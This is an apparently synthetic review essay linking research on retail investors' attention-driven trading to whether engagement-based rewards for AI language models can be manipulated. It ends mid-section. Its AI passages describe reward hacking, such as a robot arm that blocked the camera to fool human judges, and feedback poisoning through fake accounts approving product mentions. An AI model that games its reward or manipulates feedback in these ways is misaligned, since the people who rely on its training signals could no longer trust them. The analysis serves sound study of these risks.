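# Retail Investors, Social-Media Attention and the Manipulability of Engagement Rewards for AI

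## Attention in markets and engagement in AI training

Retail investors are individuals who trade shares for themselves, unlike institutions such as pension funds and hedge funds. Finance researchers have argued since the late 1990s that many of these investors buy a stock partly because they noticed it, whatever its merits. A promoter can create that attention, for example by posting a burst of messages on a forum. Some AI developers train their systems on users' reactions, such as likes, clicks and continued conversation, which also depend on what users notice. This raises the question of whether rewards based on these reactions can be exploited in the same way.

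### Attention and sentiment

Attention here means how much notice a stock gets. Barber and Odean (2008), in *All That Glitters*, explain that it should matter to buyers because an investor can choose among thousands of stocks but has time to weigh only a few. Something first brings a few stocks to mind, and the investor then compares only those. As they put it, "preferences determine choices after attention has determined the choice set." People with opposite tastes can both choose this way. A contrarian buys a stock that has crashed, a trend follower buys one that has soared, and neither considers one that barely moved all year. Attention-driven buying is net buying that happens because people noticed a stock, whatever its merits. Attention can still be a decent guide if the features that catch a buyer's eye are also the ones that matter to that buyer.

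Researchers cannot ask hundreds of thousands of investors which stocks they noticed on a given day, so they rely on proxies. Barber and Odean used three: whether a stock was in the day's news, whether its trading volume was unusually high, and whether its price had moved sharply the day before. Each has an obvious flaw. Their news data did not distinguish a routine press release from the indictment of a famous chief executive. A few large funds can produce heavy volume in a stock without any small investor noticing it. Buyers can also cause a price jump themselves, so Barber and Odean used the previous day's return instead of the same day's.

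Later researchers count social-media posts. One team, whose work the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) described, analysed millions of posts on StockTwits, Seeking Alpha and Twitter and built daily indexes of attention and sentiment. Attention is how many posts there are, and sentiment is whether they are positive or negative. A thousand messages calling a company a fraud amount to high attention and very negative sentiment. The difference matters for manipulation because someone who only wants a stock noticed does not have to persuade anybody.

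### Three reasons for the same trade

Ten thousand small investors might buy the same stock on the same day for different reasons. One is common news, as when they all read that the company's profits doubled and each independently concludes that the shares are worth more. Another is common attention, as when the stock tops the list of the day's biggest movers in their trading app, so they all think of it at once without learning anything about its value. A third is imitation, when some buy because they see others buying.

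In the strict sense, investors herd only when they imitate others. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, a survey for the International Monetary Fund, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) said an investor herds if she would have invested without knowing what others had decided, but decides not to after learning that they declined, or the reverse. They distinguished this from "spurious herding", where people with similar information and similar problems reach similar decisions without copying each other, as when everyone sells shares because interest rates have jumped. Many people use the word more loosely. The UC Davis Graduate School of Management, describing research on customers of the trading app Robinhood, used "herding" for investors flocking into the same stocks at the same time, which could happen without any copying if the same stocks caught their attention.

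Common attention needs its own category because it fits awkwardly into the division between spurious and intentional herding. It is spurious by the counterfactual test, since nobody changes a decision after watching others. But Bikhchandani and Sharma call spurious herding efficient because people are responding sensibly to what they know, and a crowd that bought whatever was at the top of a list can't be defended that way.

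Unlike the other two, imitation destroys information. In the basic model that Bikhchandani and Sharma set out, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each investor in a queue gets a private hint that is right with probability *p*, which is greater than one half. Each investor also sees what the people ahead did, but not their hints.

- Angela, at the head of the queue, has only her own hint and follows it. Say she buys.
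- Bob can infer that Angela's hint was good. If his is good too, he buys. If his is bad, the two hints cancel and he tosses a coin.
- Claire sees two purchases. Even with a bad hint she should buy, because her hint cancels Angela's and Bob's purchase is more likely to reflect a good hint than a bad one.
- David knows that Claire would have bought regardless, so he learns nothing from her purchase. He is in her position, and he buys as well, as does everyone behind him.

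From Claire onwards, a purchase carries no private information. With *p* at 0.55, the queue settles on the wrong choice with probability 0.434, only slightly below the 0.45 probability that one person acting alone on a single hint chooses wrongly. In this model, an observer learns little more from a thousand purchases than from the first two. The model holds the investment's price fixed, but on a stock exchange early buyers push the price up, which changes the calculation for later buyers.

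The three causes are hard to tell apart in trading records, which show what someone bought but not why. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, criticised earlier empirical work for treating clusters of trades as herding when a public announcement could have produced the same clusters. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubted that much imitation happened in individual stocks, because investors could rarely see one another's holdings soon enough to copy them. That argument is weaker now that people post their trades on forums the same day.

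When a chatbot's answers get many likes, the reason is similarly hard to identify. The answers may have been good, they may have had some feature that everyone noticed, or people may have liked what others had already liked.

### How a reward shapes a language model

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no particular tendency to answer questions well. They then train it further, in part by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains points for putting a mug in the sink and loses points for breaking it.

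A language model's trials are its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate each response with one or more reward signals, and adjust the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. If a model writes four answers to a question about boiling eggs and the third scores highest, training shifts the model's internal numbers slightly so that similar text comes up more often. The score doesn't show why the third answer won. It may have given the correct time, or it may have opened with a friendly remark. As the process repeats with many thousands of prompts, whatever features the highest-scoring answers tend to share become more common.

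The score can come from an engagement signal, a record of user behaviour that developers treat as a measure of quality, such as a tap on a heart under an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also lists a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) adds asking for a new answer and closing the tab. OpenAI and Meta have both trained models on user reactions.

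Live users cannot react to every trial answer that a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict a human judgement or reaction, and use its score to train the first. Given a conversation and a possible reply, for instance, it might predict a 3% chance that the user will react with a heart. In the older and more common arrangement, the reward model predicts which of two answers a paid rater would prefer. With user reactions, the heart is a proxy for whether the answer helped the user, and the predicted heart is a proxy for the actual heart. Either proxy can be inaccurate. Evidence about investors could only bear on the first, because it concerns what people do and why, not how accurately a reward model predicts their reactions.

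Optimisation pressure is how hard training pushes a model towards higher reward. It grows when developers train for longer or give one reward more weight against the others. It shrinks when they charge the model for changing. In most training of this sort, Lambert reports, the quantity that the model maximises is

score = r − λD

where r is the reward model's score, D measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those it started with (the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and λ sets the price of drifting. Suppose a gushing answer earns 0.9 but lies 2 units from the model's original habits, while a plain one earns 0.7 and lies 0.5 away. At λ = 0.1 the gushing answer wins, by 0.70 to 0.65. At λ = 0.2 the plain one wins, by 0.60 to 0.50. The reward model and the two answers are the same in both cases, and only the pressure differs.

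Every reward of this kind is a proxy, and proxies tend to fail under pressure. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is often stated as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure." *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the stronger claim that when a proxy omits part of the goal, optimisation will sacrifice any amount of the omitted part for a tiny gain in the rest. How closely real training approaches that limit is an empirical question. Over-optimisation is a milder and better-defined idea. It means training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings a better result.

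Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In the best-known case, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points circled a lagoon, hitting the same reappearing targets instead of finishing the race. A second case from Dharna and colleagues' collection is more relevant here because people gave the reward. Human judges watched a robot arm on a screen and decided whether it had grasped an object. The arm learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp, and the judges honestly reported what they saw.

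### Two ways to exploit the signal

Reactions can mislead training in two ways, which the literature does not always separate. One is feedback poisoning, in which outsiders submit false or strategic feedback to change a trained model. For example, a company might run several hundred accounts that approve every answer mentioning its product, hoping that the next version of the model will mention it more. The market counterpart is a promoter who floods a forum with posts about a stock.

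In the other case, no outsider intervenes. Ordinary users react as they please, and training reinforces whatever raises the count. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, and a model trained against it will then write longer answers that are no better. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model recognizing that it is cheating, just as the program that played CoastRunners had no concept of a race.

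Researchers who classify the forms of Goodhart's law call one of them "adversarial", but the term can be confusing because papers use it differently. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains it as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy, which suggests outsiders. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses it for a model that actively manipulates the proxy during its own training, and describes the models of 2022 as too weak to do this. The length example fits neither description and requires less deliberate action than either.

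A developer could solve the problem of faked reactions by finding and deleting them. This would not help when training itself exploits the reward, because every reaction may be sincere. The two problems can also combine. A few planted approvals can teach the reward model to favour a phrase, and training then spreads that phrase to conversations the planters had no part in.

### What the comparison requires

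Evidence about small investors is relevant to training AI on engagement only if what users notice affects their reactions separately from how good the answer is. If users tap the heart because they noticed that an answer was right, attention is helping them reward good answers. The worry applies to features that stand out without making the answer better, such as a warm opening line.

Attention also has to push reactions in one direction to have a net effect. An eye-catching answer that draws as many extra complaints as compliments gains nothing on balance, just as a stock that attracts equal numbers of new buyers and new sellers sees no net buying. This is why economists look at purchases minus sales rather than total trading. The effect also depends on the interface, because annoyed users can't offset pleased ones if the only button expresses approval.

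Users' errors must also be shared to distort the reward model. If a million people misjudge answers independently, their mistakes largely cancel out when averaged, and the reward model learns something close to the truth. Common attention and imitation are dangerous because they lead people to make the same mistakes. But users can imitate one another only if they see one another's reactions, and they mostly can't do that in a private chat as they can on a public post with a visible count.

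Barber and Odean's account depends on investors having to search through thousands of stocks, whereas a person talking to a chatbot usually sees only one answer. If attention distorts people's reactions to chatbot answers, it must do so in some other way, perhaps by affecting which answers they react to at all.

Finally, the distortion affects the trained model only if the reward model picks up the feature that people noticed, optimisation is strong enough to make the trained model produce more of it, and rewards for accuracy or safety do not outweigh the gain. Outsiders also need enough accounts, or enough influence per account, to change what the reward model would learn from everyone else's feedback.

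## Why attention affects buying more than selling

Attention raises net buying only if it brings in more buyers than sellers. Barber and Odean argue that it usually does among small investors, because finding a share to buy is much harder than finding one to sell.

### The search argument

Buyers have thousands of stocks to choose from and mainly consider the few they have noticed. Choosing what to sell is easier because there are fewer options. At the large discount brokerage whose records Barber and Odean studied, the average household held 4.3 stocks and the median household 2.6. Someone who owns three stocks can consider each one without needing a headline as a reminder.

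The argument also depends on small investors rarely selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has dropped. Investors who were happy to sell short could sell almost any stock on the market, so they would have about as many to consider when selling as when buying. But only 0.29% of positions at the discount brokerage were short. If a newspaper reports that a company is in trouble, most readers who agree have no shares in it to sell, whereas any reader who thinks the company is now a bargain can buy.

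Investors tend to choose which of their stocks to sell by looking at how each has performed. Tax-conscious investors sell losers because the losses reduce their tax bill. Many investors do the opposite, selling winners and holding on to losers, apparently to put off the regret of accepting a loss. Economists call this the disposition effect, and it is one of the rival explanations for lopsided trading.

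Professional managers own many more stocks than individual investors, some routinely sell short, and they can use computers to screen the market for, say, companies with a low price relative to their earnings. Barber and Odean therefore expected attention to affect professionals less.

The idea that attention affects buying more than selling departed from the standard view. Many models of financial markets treat a sale as a negative purchase, so a burst of attention would increase buying and selling equally. The economist Robert Merton had also suggested that people save effort by following only a few stocks. If they traded only those, headlines about an unfamiliar company would not lead them to buy its stock.

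### Measuring the balance of buying and selling

Barber and Odean measured the balance with the buy-sell imbalance of a group of investors:

imbalance = (purchases − sales) / (purchases + sales)

The buy-sell imbalance is +100% if the group only buys, −100% if it only sells, and zero if purchases equal sales. At +33%, the group makes two purchases for every sale.

A hypothetical example shows how attention can change the imbalance between buying and selling. Suppose 1,000 people don't own a stock and 40 people do. On a quiet day, 1% of the non-holders think about the stock and a tenth of those buy it, so there is one purchase. 5% of the holders sell, so there are two sales. The imbalance is (1 − 2)/(1 + 2), or −33%. The next day, the stock is widely covered in the news. 10% of the non-holders think about it and a tenth of those buy, so there are ten purchases. Selling doubles to 10% of the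 holders, or four sales. The imbalance is (10 − 4)/(10 + 4), or +43%.

Ten times as many people considered the stock on the noisy day as on the quiet day, but they were no more likely to buy it. If the news had also multiplied selling by ten, there would have been 20 sales, and the imbalance would have stayed at −33%.

Barber and Odean built the same idea into a mathematical model of trading. Let *y* be the surprise in a company's latest news, which can be good or bad, and let φ² be the average value of *y*². They assume that small investors' expected purchases and sales are

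purchases = m(A + y²)

sales = m(A + κy² + (1 − κ)φ²)

Here *m* sets the overall amount of trading, *A* is trading that has nothing to do with attention, and κ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is how strongly attention affects selling compared with buying. Subtracting one from the other gives

net buying = m(1 − κ)(y² − φ²)

Since *y* is squared, good and bad news of the same size have the same effect. Small investors are net buyers when the news is bigger than usual and net sellers when it is smaller. In their simulations, Barber and Odean set *m*, *A* and φ to 2 and κ to 0.5. A surprise of 4 in either direction produces 36 expected purchases and 24 sales, while no surprise produces 4 purchases and 8 sales. Investors are net sellers on quiet days because the model assumes that buying and selling balance out over time, not necessarily because they think less of the stocks.

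### What the brokerage records show

The main records cover about 1.08 million purchases and 0.89 million sales of common stocks by 78,000 households at the large discount brokerage from 1991 to 1996. Barber and Odean also had trades from the late 1990s by 665,533 customers of a large full-service brokerage and 14,667 account holders at a small discount brokerage that appealed to more active traders. They compared these trades with those of 43 professional money managers. Some were momentum managers, who buy stocks that have been rising, some were value managers, who look for stocks that seem cheap, and the rest ran diversified portfolios.

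To find unusually busy stocks, they divided each stock's trading volume on a given day by its daily average over the previous 252 trading days (about a year). They ranked the stocks by this ratio, split them into ten equal groups, and halved the busiest group to isolate the top twentieth. They then calculated the imbalance for each type of investor in each group, and did the same with stocks ranked by the previous day's return. The table gives the average imbalances in per cent, based on the number of trades rather than their dollar value.

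| Investors | Lowest-volume tenth | Highest-volume twentieth | Worst twentieth by previous day's return | Best twentieth by previous day's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large discount brokerage | −18.15 | +29.5 | +29.4 | +24.0 |
| Large full-service brokerage | −25.3 | +19.3 | +25.8 | +9.0 |
| Small discount brokerage | −20.5 | +17.3 | +17.3 | +3.8 |
| Momentum managers | +14.7 | +6.7 | −21.0 | +21.5 |
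| Value managers | +34.6 | +4.8 | +17.3 | −17.3 |
| Diversified managers | +12.5 | +8.1 | +10.9 | +7.6 |

At the large discount brokerage, customers' purchases rose relative to their sales at every step from the quietest stocks to the busiest. Customers made about seven purchases for every ten sales of the quietest stocks and more than eighteen for every ten sales of the busiest. Heavy trading can't produce this by itself, because every share someone buys is sold by someone else. If small investors are net buyers of busy stocks, other investors must be net sellers.

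The imbalance at that brokerage was U-shaped in returns. It fell from +29.4% after the worst days to +1.8% in the eighth of the ten groups, then rose to +24.0% after the best days. Shared information does not easily explain this, since good and bad news would both have to make a stock look worth buying. The other two brokerages fit the pattern less well, because their customers clearly bought the previous day's biggest losers but bought the biggest winners much less, and by dollar value were net sellers of the winners. The evidence that attention leads people to buy is therefore stronger for falls than for rises.

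News had a smaller effect. At the large discount brokerage, the buy-sell imbalance was +9.35% for stocks in that day's news and +2.70% for other stocks. At the full-service brokerage, the figures were +16.17% and −1.84%. Barber and Odean consider news the least informative of their three proxies for attention and volume the most. The pattern also held among the largest companies, where the imbalance at the large discount brokerage rose from −31.9% on the lowest-volume days to +28.3% on the highest.

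The professionals made more purchases than sales overall, so the relevant comparison is how their figures change across the table. All three groups leaned less towards buying in busy stocks than in quiet ones, the reverse of the small investors' pattern. After big price moves, momentum managers bought winners and sold losers, while value managers did the opposite. Attention could explain these trades, but the managers' stated strategies also require them. Diversified managers leaned less towards buying after extreme returns than after moderate ones.

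### Is it only that small investors can't sell short?

Small investors rarely sell short, which could produce these figures even without a search problem. Suppose a dramatic event makes people disagree about a company. Investors who become optimistic can buy the stock, but those who become pessimistic can sell only if they already own it. Small investors would then be net buyers after dramatic events even if attention affected optimists and pessimists equally.

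Barber and Odean tested whether limits on selling explain the difference by counting only trades in stocks the investor already owned, where nothing prevents a sale. People mostly sell such stocks, so nearly all the buy-sell imbalances were negative, but they still rose with attention. At the large discount brokerage, the imbalance rose from −54% in the lowest-volume group to −25% in the highest. Barber and Odean also compared stocks with and without exchange-traded options, which give pessimists another way to bet on a fall, and found very similar patterns in both. They accept that limits on selling may contribute, but conclude that these limits can't be the whole explanation.

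The test gave a weaker result for price rises. At the full-service brokerage, the buy-sell imbalance in stocks that customers already owned was +4% after the worst days, about −21% after middling ones and −30% after the best. Owners were selling stocks that had risen, as the disposition effect predicts, and any attention the rise attracted did not offset these sales.

Brokers' advice is another possible cause. Charles Lee found in 1992 that small traders were net buyers after both good and bad earnings surprises. He suggested that brokers, who recommend buying more often than selling, might be calling their clients at those times. This explanation doesn't fit the discount brokerages well, because they generally leave customers to pick their own stocks, and the large discount brokerage showed the strongest pattern.

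### Robinhood users

In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied users of the trading app Robinhood, whom they expected to be especially prone to attention-driven buying. Robinhood charged no commission and had 13 million users by May 2020, half of them first-time investors. The website Robintrack recorded roughly every hour from May 2018 to August 2020 how many Robinhood users held each stock. These counts show people entering and leaving a stock, but not how much they traded. To see whether that mattered, the researchers calculated both new holders and net purchases from the older discount-brokerage records, and found a correlation of 87% between the two.

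On an average day, the ten stocks that Robinhood users bought most accounted for 35% of their net buying, compared with 24% for American retail investors in general. Selling was less concentrated in both groups, as the search argument predicts, at 25% for Robinhood users and 14% for retail investors generally. By this measure, Robinhood users' buying and selling were both more concentrated than those of retail investors generally, but the gap between buying and selling was about ten percentage points in each group.

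The researchers then looked at days when users rushed into a particular stock. They took stocks that had at least 100 holders on Robinhood and were gaining more, ranked them each day by the percentage increase in holders, and called the top 0.5% herding episodes. This gave 4,884 episodes, or about nine a day among about 7,200 stocks. These episodes are herding only in a loose sense. The average stock gained about 1,100 holders and its price rose 14% that day, mostly at the opening of trading, but about a third of the episodes came on days when the price fell sharply.

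Measures of attention predicted these episodes. A stock was about ten percentage points more likely to have an episode if it had had one the day before, and about five points more likely if its price move had been among the 20 largest in either direction. Unusual trading volume, Google searches, news coverage and earnings announcements were also associated with a higher chance of an episode. Other researchers have directly studied users' Reddit posts about stocks.

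Rushes to sell were milder than rushes to buy. Among the 0.5% of stocks with the steepest falls in holders, the median stock lost 10% of its Robinhood holders in a day. In the buying episodes, the median gain was 47% before the pandemic and 83% after it began. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a stock can't lose more than 100% of its holders but can gain more than that. About half of the selling rushes came within five days of a buying rush in the same stock, which suggests that many of the sellers had just bought it.

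### Outages and the list of top movers

Other investors see the same news as Robinhood users, so predicting herding episodes from attention doesn't show that Robinhood users behave differently. The app's outages in 2020 allowed a cleaner comparison. It was down for almost the whole trading day on March 2, and for shorter periods on March 3 and June 18, while customers of other brokers could keep trading. On March 2, retail investors' share of all trades fell by 0.7 percentage points across the market, from a usual 12.1%. In the 50 stocks that the researchers' model rated most likely to have a herding episode, it fell by 4.9 points, from a usual 17.7%. Heavy trading might have caused the outage, but volume that day was only the twelfth highest of the 21 days around it. The test shows that Robinhood users traded high-attention stocks unusually heavily. It can't show whether they were mainly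 buying, because an outage stops both buying and selling.

The Robinhood app seems to have directed some of this attention. Its "Top Mover" list showed the 20 stocks with the largest percentage price changes that day, mixing risers and fallers, whereas most financial websites list them separately and display the risers more prominently. Robinhood users bought risers and fallers about equally. Other retail investors bought risers far more than fallers, making about 133 fewer net purchases of a faller than of a riser of the same rank. This fits the idea that people bought what the list showed them, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that Robinhood happened to attract more people who like to buy after a fall.

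Barber and colleagues could separate the two because Robinhood left companies worth less than $300 million off the list. They compared stocks worth $300 million to $350 million that had moved enough to appear on it with stocks worth $250 million to $300 million that had moved by a similar amount. Buying by Robinhood users jumped at the $300 million cutoff but not at $250 million, where nothing about the list changed. The researchers had to reconstruct the list from price data, and the comparison covers only companies near the cutoff, but it is hard to see what besides the list would make users buy more of a company worth $301 million than of one worth $299 million.

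This result is the most useful one for thinking about other systems that depend on what users notice, because the list changed what people bought even though it was accurate and no promoter had planted anything on it.

### What happened to the prices

After a herding episode, the stock lost an average of 3.5% relative to the market over the next five trading days and 4.7% over the next 20. Almost two-thirds of the stocks had losses. Losses were larger after larger increases in the number of holders. In the more than 20,000 cases where a stock's holders increased by at least 10% in a day, the average loss over the following month was 1.8%. In the 45 cases where they increased by at least 750%, the average loss was 19.6%.

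The researchers found a loss of between 2.6% and 2.9% over five days, even after allowing for the fact that stocks often fall back after a jump. Stocks also fell when the rush followed an overnight price drop, where there was no jump to reverse. The losses appeared only in companies worth less than $1 billion, where a crowd of small buyers can more easily move the price. These findings make it likely that the buying itself pushed prices too high, though the outside investors who bought the same stocks on the same days probably contributed. Short sellers traded much more heavily in these stocks, which suggests that they also thought the prices were too high.

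Over the weeks around an episode, Robinhood users as a group sold for about 4.3% less, on average, than they had paid. Their portfolios as a whole did not reliably underperform standard benchmarks, so these losses came from particular episodes and are weak evidence of how the average user fared.

### Contrarians and the supply of liquidity

If attention alone drove buying, people would buy about as much after a crash as after a surge, while contrarians would buy only after the crash. Ardia, Aymard and Cenesizoglu (2025), in *Examining high-frequency patterns in Robinhood users' trading behavior*, used hourly Robintrack counts to compare these explanations. They converted all changes to daily rates and adjusted price moves for each stock's usual volatility. In the hour or night after an extreme fall, a stock gained new holders at a rate of 21.2 a day, compared with 8.5 after an extreme rise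 and seven or eight after an ordinary move. Five periods later, the rates were 12.9 after a fall and 11.6 after a rise.

So the U-shape takes several hours to appear. At first, investors respond almost entirely to falling prices, and rising stocks attract a comparable number of buyers only later. This explains why Barber and colleagues found that Robinhood users bought winners and losers about equally over a day. Attention therefore explains only part of what these investors do. A dramatic price move makes them notice a stock, but many seem to prefer buying after a fall, particularly in large companies.

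Some of this contrarian buying might be accidental. With a limit order, an investor instructs a broker to buy only if the price drops to a set level. If the investor forgets the order, a later fall triggers the purchase, and the investor appears to have bought in response to the fall. Barber and Odean raised this possibility but couldn't test it because their records didn't distinguish limit orders from others. Limit orders would fill while the price was falling, but Ardia and colleagues found unusual buying only after the hour of an extreme fall. This timing assumes that the Robintrack data lagged by 45 minutes, as they estimated, but they reached the same conclusion with lags of 30 and 60 minutes.

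*Individual Investor Trading and Stock Returns* (Kaniel, Saar and Titman, 2008) poses a more serious challenge. It covers all orders that individuals executed on the New York Stock Exchange from 2000 to 2003, a total of $1.55 trillion of trading in 2,034 stocks. For each stock, Kaniel, Saar and Titman identified weeks when individuals bought or sold much more heavily than in the previous nine weeks. Heavy buying came after the stock had fallen 2.5% relative to the market over 20 trading days, and heavy selling came after it had risen 3.2%. Over the next 20 days, the stock beat the market by 0.80% after heavy buying and trailed it by 0.33% after heavy selling.

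Kaniel and colleagues explain this by the supply of liquidity, meaning the willingness to take the other side when someone needs to trade quickly. Suppose a pension fund needs to sell a million shares quickly. There aren't enough buyers at the current price, so the fund accepts less, and small investors buy at the lower price. Once the fund has finished selling, the price recovers, and the small investors have in effect been paid for buying when the fund needed to sell. This fits the finding that gains were larger in stocks that are harder to trade, at 1.40% against 0.42% in the easiest. It also fits the finding that prices were still falling during the weeks of heavy buying. Prices should have been rising if the individuals had been acting on good private information, or if their own enthusiasm had been driving the market.

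Liquidity supply can explain why retail investors buy after falls, but not why they also buy after rises, the other half of Barber and Odean's U-shape, because supplying liquidity to eager buyers means selling. It also doesn't obviously explain net buying on high-volume days in general, unless large funds usually sell on those days, and it doesn't explain the jump at Robinhood's $300 million cutoff.

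The two sets of findings partly concern different events. Kaniel and colleagues measured dollars over whole weeks, and the price falls before heavy buying were modest on average. Barber and Odean's clearest results come from counting trades on the day of an unusual event or the day after. When they counted dollars instead, the buying of winners weakened or disappeared. The Robinhood episodes differ even more from Kaniel and colleagues' weeks of heavy buying. Prices rose 14% on the day of the average Robinhood episode but fell 1.1% during those weeks. Small investors were probably pushing the price up in the Robinhood episodes and cushioning a fall in the weeks Kaniel and colleagues studied.

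Later work supports this reading. Columbia Business School described a study of $2.6 trillion of retail trades from 2003 to 2007, which also found that small investors' net buying predicted higher returns for one to three months. *Resolving a Paradox* (2023), by Barber, Lin and Odean, explains how this can be true when retail investors lose money on average. The earlier tests gave every stock equal weight, while retail purchases are concentrated in a few attention-grabbing stocks. The paper tested a strategy of buying the fifth of stocks with the most net retail buying and selling short the fifth with the most net retail selling. The strategy lost 14.8% a year among stocks with heavy retail trading and gained 6.6% a year among the others. Small investors' purchases look harmless or even well judged in most stocks most of the time, and the losses occur in the stocks where those purchases are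 concentrated.

### What the attention proxies miss

All of this evidence depends on guesses about what people noticed. Trading volume is the best of Barber and Odean's proxies for attention, partly because the link is nearly circular. If an unusual number of people trade a stock, an unusual number must have been paying attention to it. This circularity doesn't explain why small investors lean towards buying, but it makes it hard to say what drew them in. A busy day could reflect a television segment or a real change in the company's prospects, and the imbalance towards buying looks the same in either case. Barber and Odean found similar results when they repeated the volume test using the next day's trades, so the pattern doesn't depend on measuring attention and buying on the same day.

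A few studies directly observe what caught investors' attention. *Attention triggers and investors' risk-taking* (Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, 2022) uses records from a broker that sent customers standardised push messages about particular stocks, so the researchers knew what had prompted a trade. Trades that followed a message had leverage (borrowed exposure) that was on average 19 percentage points higher than other trades. This is good evidence that a simple notification changes how people invest, but it concerns how much risk they took, so it can't settle how far attention favours buying over selling. The Robinhood list provides the closest evidence on that question because it isolates the effect of display on the number of new holders, though only for unusually inexperienced investors who could not sell short on the app.

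## Whether retail trades follow social-media posts

The brokerage studies measured attention by trading volume, price moves and news, all of which are difficult or expensive to fake, whereas social-media posts cost little to produce. If more posts about a stock cause small investors to trade it more, and most of the extra trades are purchases, a promoter with enough accounts could create demand for the stock without changing anything about the company. A correlation between posts and trades isn't enough to establish that the posts cause the trades.

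### What else could link posts and trades

Posting and trading might rise and fall together for three reasons. Posts may lead people to trade. Something else, such as an earnings report or a sudden price move, may lead people to do both. Or trades may lead to posts (reverse causality), because people like to talk about what they have just bought, and because heavy buying moves the price, which other people then discuss.

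Social-media posts and retail purchases can rise together because both respond to the same news. Suppose a drug company announces good trial results, and that day 20,000 small investors buy the stock and people write 5,000 posts about it. The next day there is no news, and there are 500 buyers and 100 posts. A researcher who compared the two days would find that posts and purchases go together, even if none of the buyers had read a post. Posts from people announcing that they had bought, say 2,000 of the 5,000, would make the link look stronger still.

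Researchers can control for common causes by comparing days with similar news and price moves, but only for the causes they have measured. They can address reverse causality by checking that the posts came before the trades, but this order doesn't show that the posts caused the trades. Someone might read news about a company, post about it, and later buy the stock because of the news.

### More posts, more trading

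GameStop, an American chain of video-game shops, is a useful case because no company announcement could account for the rise in its share price, from $19.03 at the start of 2021 to $483 on the morning of January 28. Much of the discussion took place on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum for speculative traders, where the proportion of comments about GameStop rose from under 1% in early 2020 to 60% at the peak.

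Betzer and Harries (2022), in *How online discussion board activity affects stock trading*, divided the trading days from January 2020 to March 2021 into half-hour windows. They counted the comments about GameStop in each window and measured trading in the next one. Because comments and trading were both growing very quickly, they compared each window with the same half-hour a week earlier. They also controlled for recent trading, returns and volatility. When comments rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), or 272% from the week before, the value of GameStop shares traded in the next half-hour was 17% higher and the value of options traded was 30% higher.

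The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. When Betzer and Harries compared each window with the half-hour just before it, a 90% increase in comments went with only about 2% more trades. A doubling of comments works out to a rise in the value of shares traded of roughly 9% by the first method and 2.5% by the second.

Reverse causality is less of a problem with half-hour windows than with daily data, because a trade at 10:40 can't cause a comment at 10:10. But a rush of buying can last for hours, so early trades can prompt comments, and later trades can follow those comments without being caused by them. Controlling for trading in the previous half-hour reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Betzer and Harries reported influence in both directions and did not claim to have established that comments caused trades.

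The study also could not show that small investors reacted more than anyone else. Under four different ways of identifying retail trades, such as counting only trades under $5,000 or only single option contracts, retail trading rose after a burst of comments, but its share of total trading did not rise consistently. Professional traders may have been watching the forum too, possibly with software that reacts faster than a person can.

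Researchers with records of individual accounts don't have to guess who was trading. Eliner and Kobilov (2023), in *To the Moon or Bust*, analysed 53.7 million trades in American stocks by customers of a global trading platform between January 2019 and March 2021. They divided each stock's daily mentions on WallStreetBets by its average over an earlier stretch of 42 trading days, so that constantly discussed stocks would not count as unusual. The fifth of stocks with the most unusual attention drew almost four times as much trading as the fifth with the least. A top-fifth ranking for posts also went with a bigger increase in trading than a top-fifth ranking for news, trading volume or the previous day's return, even when the same regression included all four measures. However, their main measure counted posts up to the close of trading that day, so many of the posts could have followed the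 trades.

Warkulat and Pelster (2024), in *Social media attention and retail investor behavior*, also matched attention on WallStreetBets to individual accounts at a large trading platform. They found that attention increased uninformed trading, which is trading that isn't based on knowledge of what a company is worth. When attention was high, investors also chose riskier stocks and put a larger share of their portfolios into each new position, so a count of trades alone understates how much their behaviour changed.

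The link also appears outside the United States and away from Reddit. France's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), studied small investors' trades in the CAC 40, an index of 40 leading French stocks, from January to November 2024. It compared these trades with the daily number and sentiment of posts on X, formerly Twitter, accounting for share prices and company announcements. Trading responded to the number of posts, but apparently not to whether they were positive or negative.

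The companies in the CAC 40 are well known, so few investors would first learn of one from a post. If the posts affected trading, they probably did so by reminding investors of a stock they already knew. That is a weaker role than attention plays in the search-problem account. A daily count also cannot rule out reverse causality, as was the case for Eliner and Kobilov.

### Does the extra trading lean towards buying?

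*The Social Signal* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of how posts relate to the balance between buying and selling. It covers the 1,500 companies that people discussed most on StockTwits, a social network for investors, and combines posts there with posts on Twitter and articles on the investment site Seeking Alpha. The data run from 2012 to 2021 and contain about 815,000 observations, each for one company on one day. The study measures attention as the company's share of all messages on a platform that day.

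American trading records don't label orders as retail, so the researchers used prices to infer which trades were. Brokers usually send small investors' orders to trading firms, which fill them at prices a tiny fraction of a cent better than the best public price. A trade at $20.0099, just under a whole cent, is therefore probably a small investor's purchase, and a trade at $20.0101, just over one, is probably a sale.

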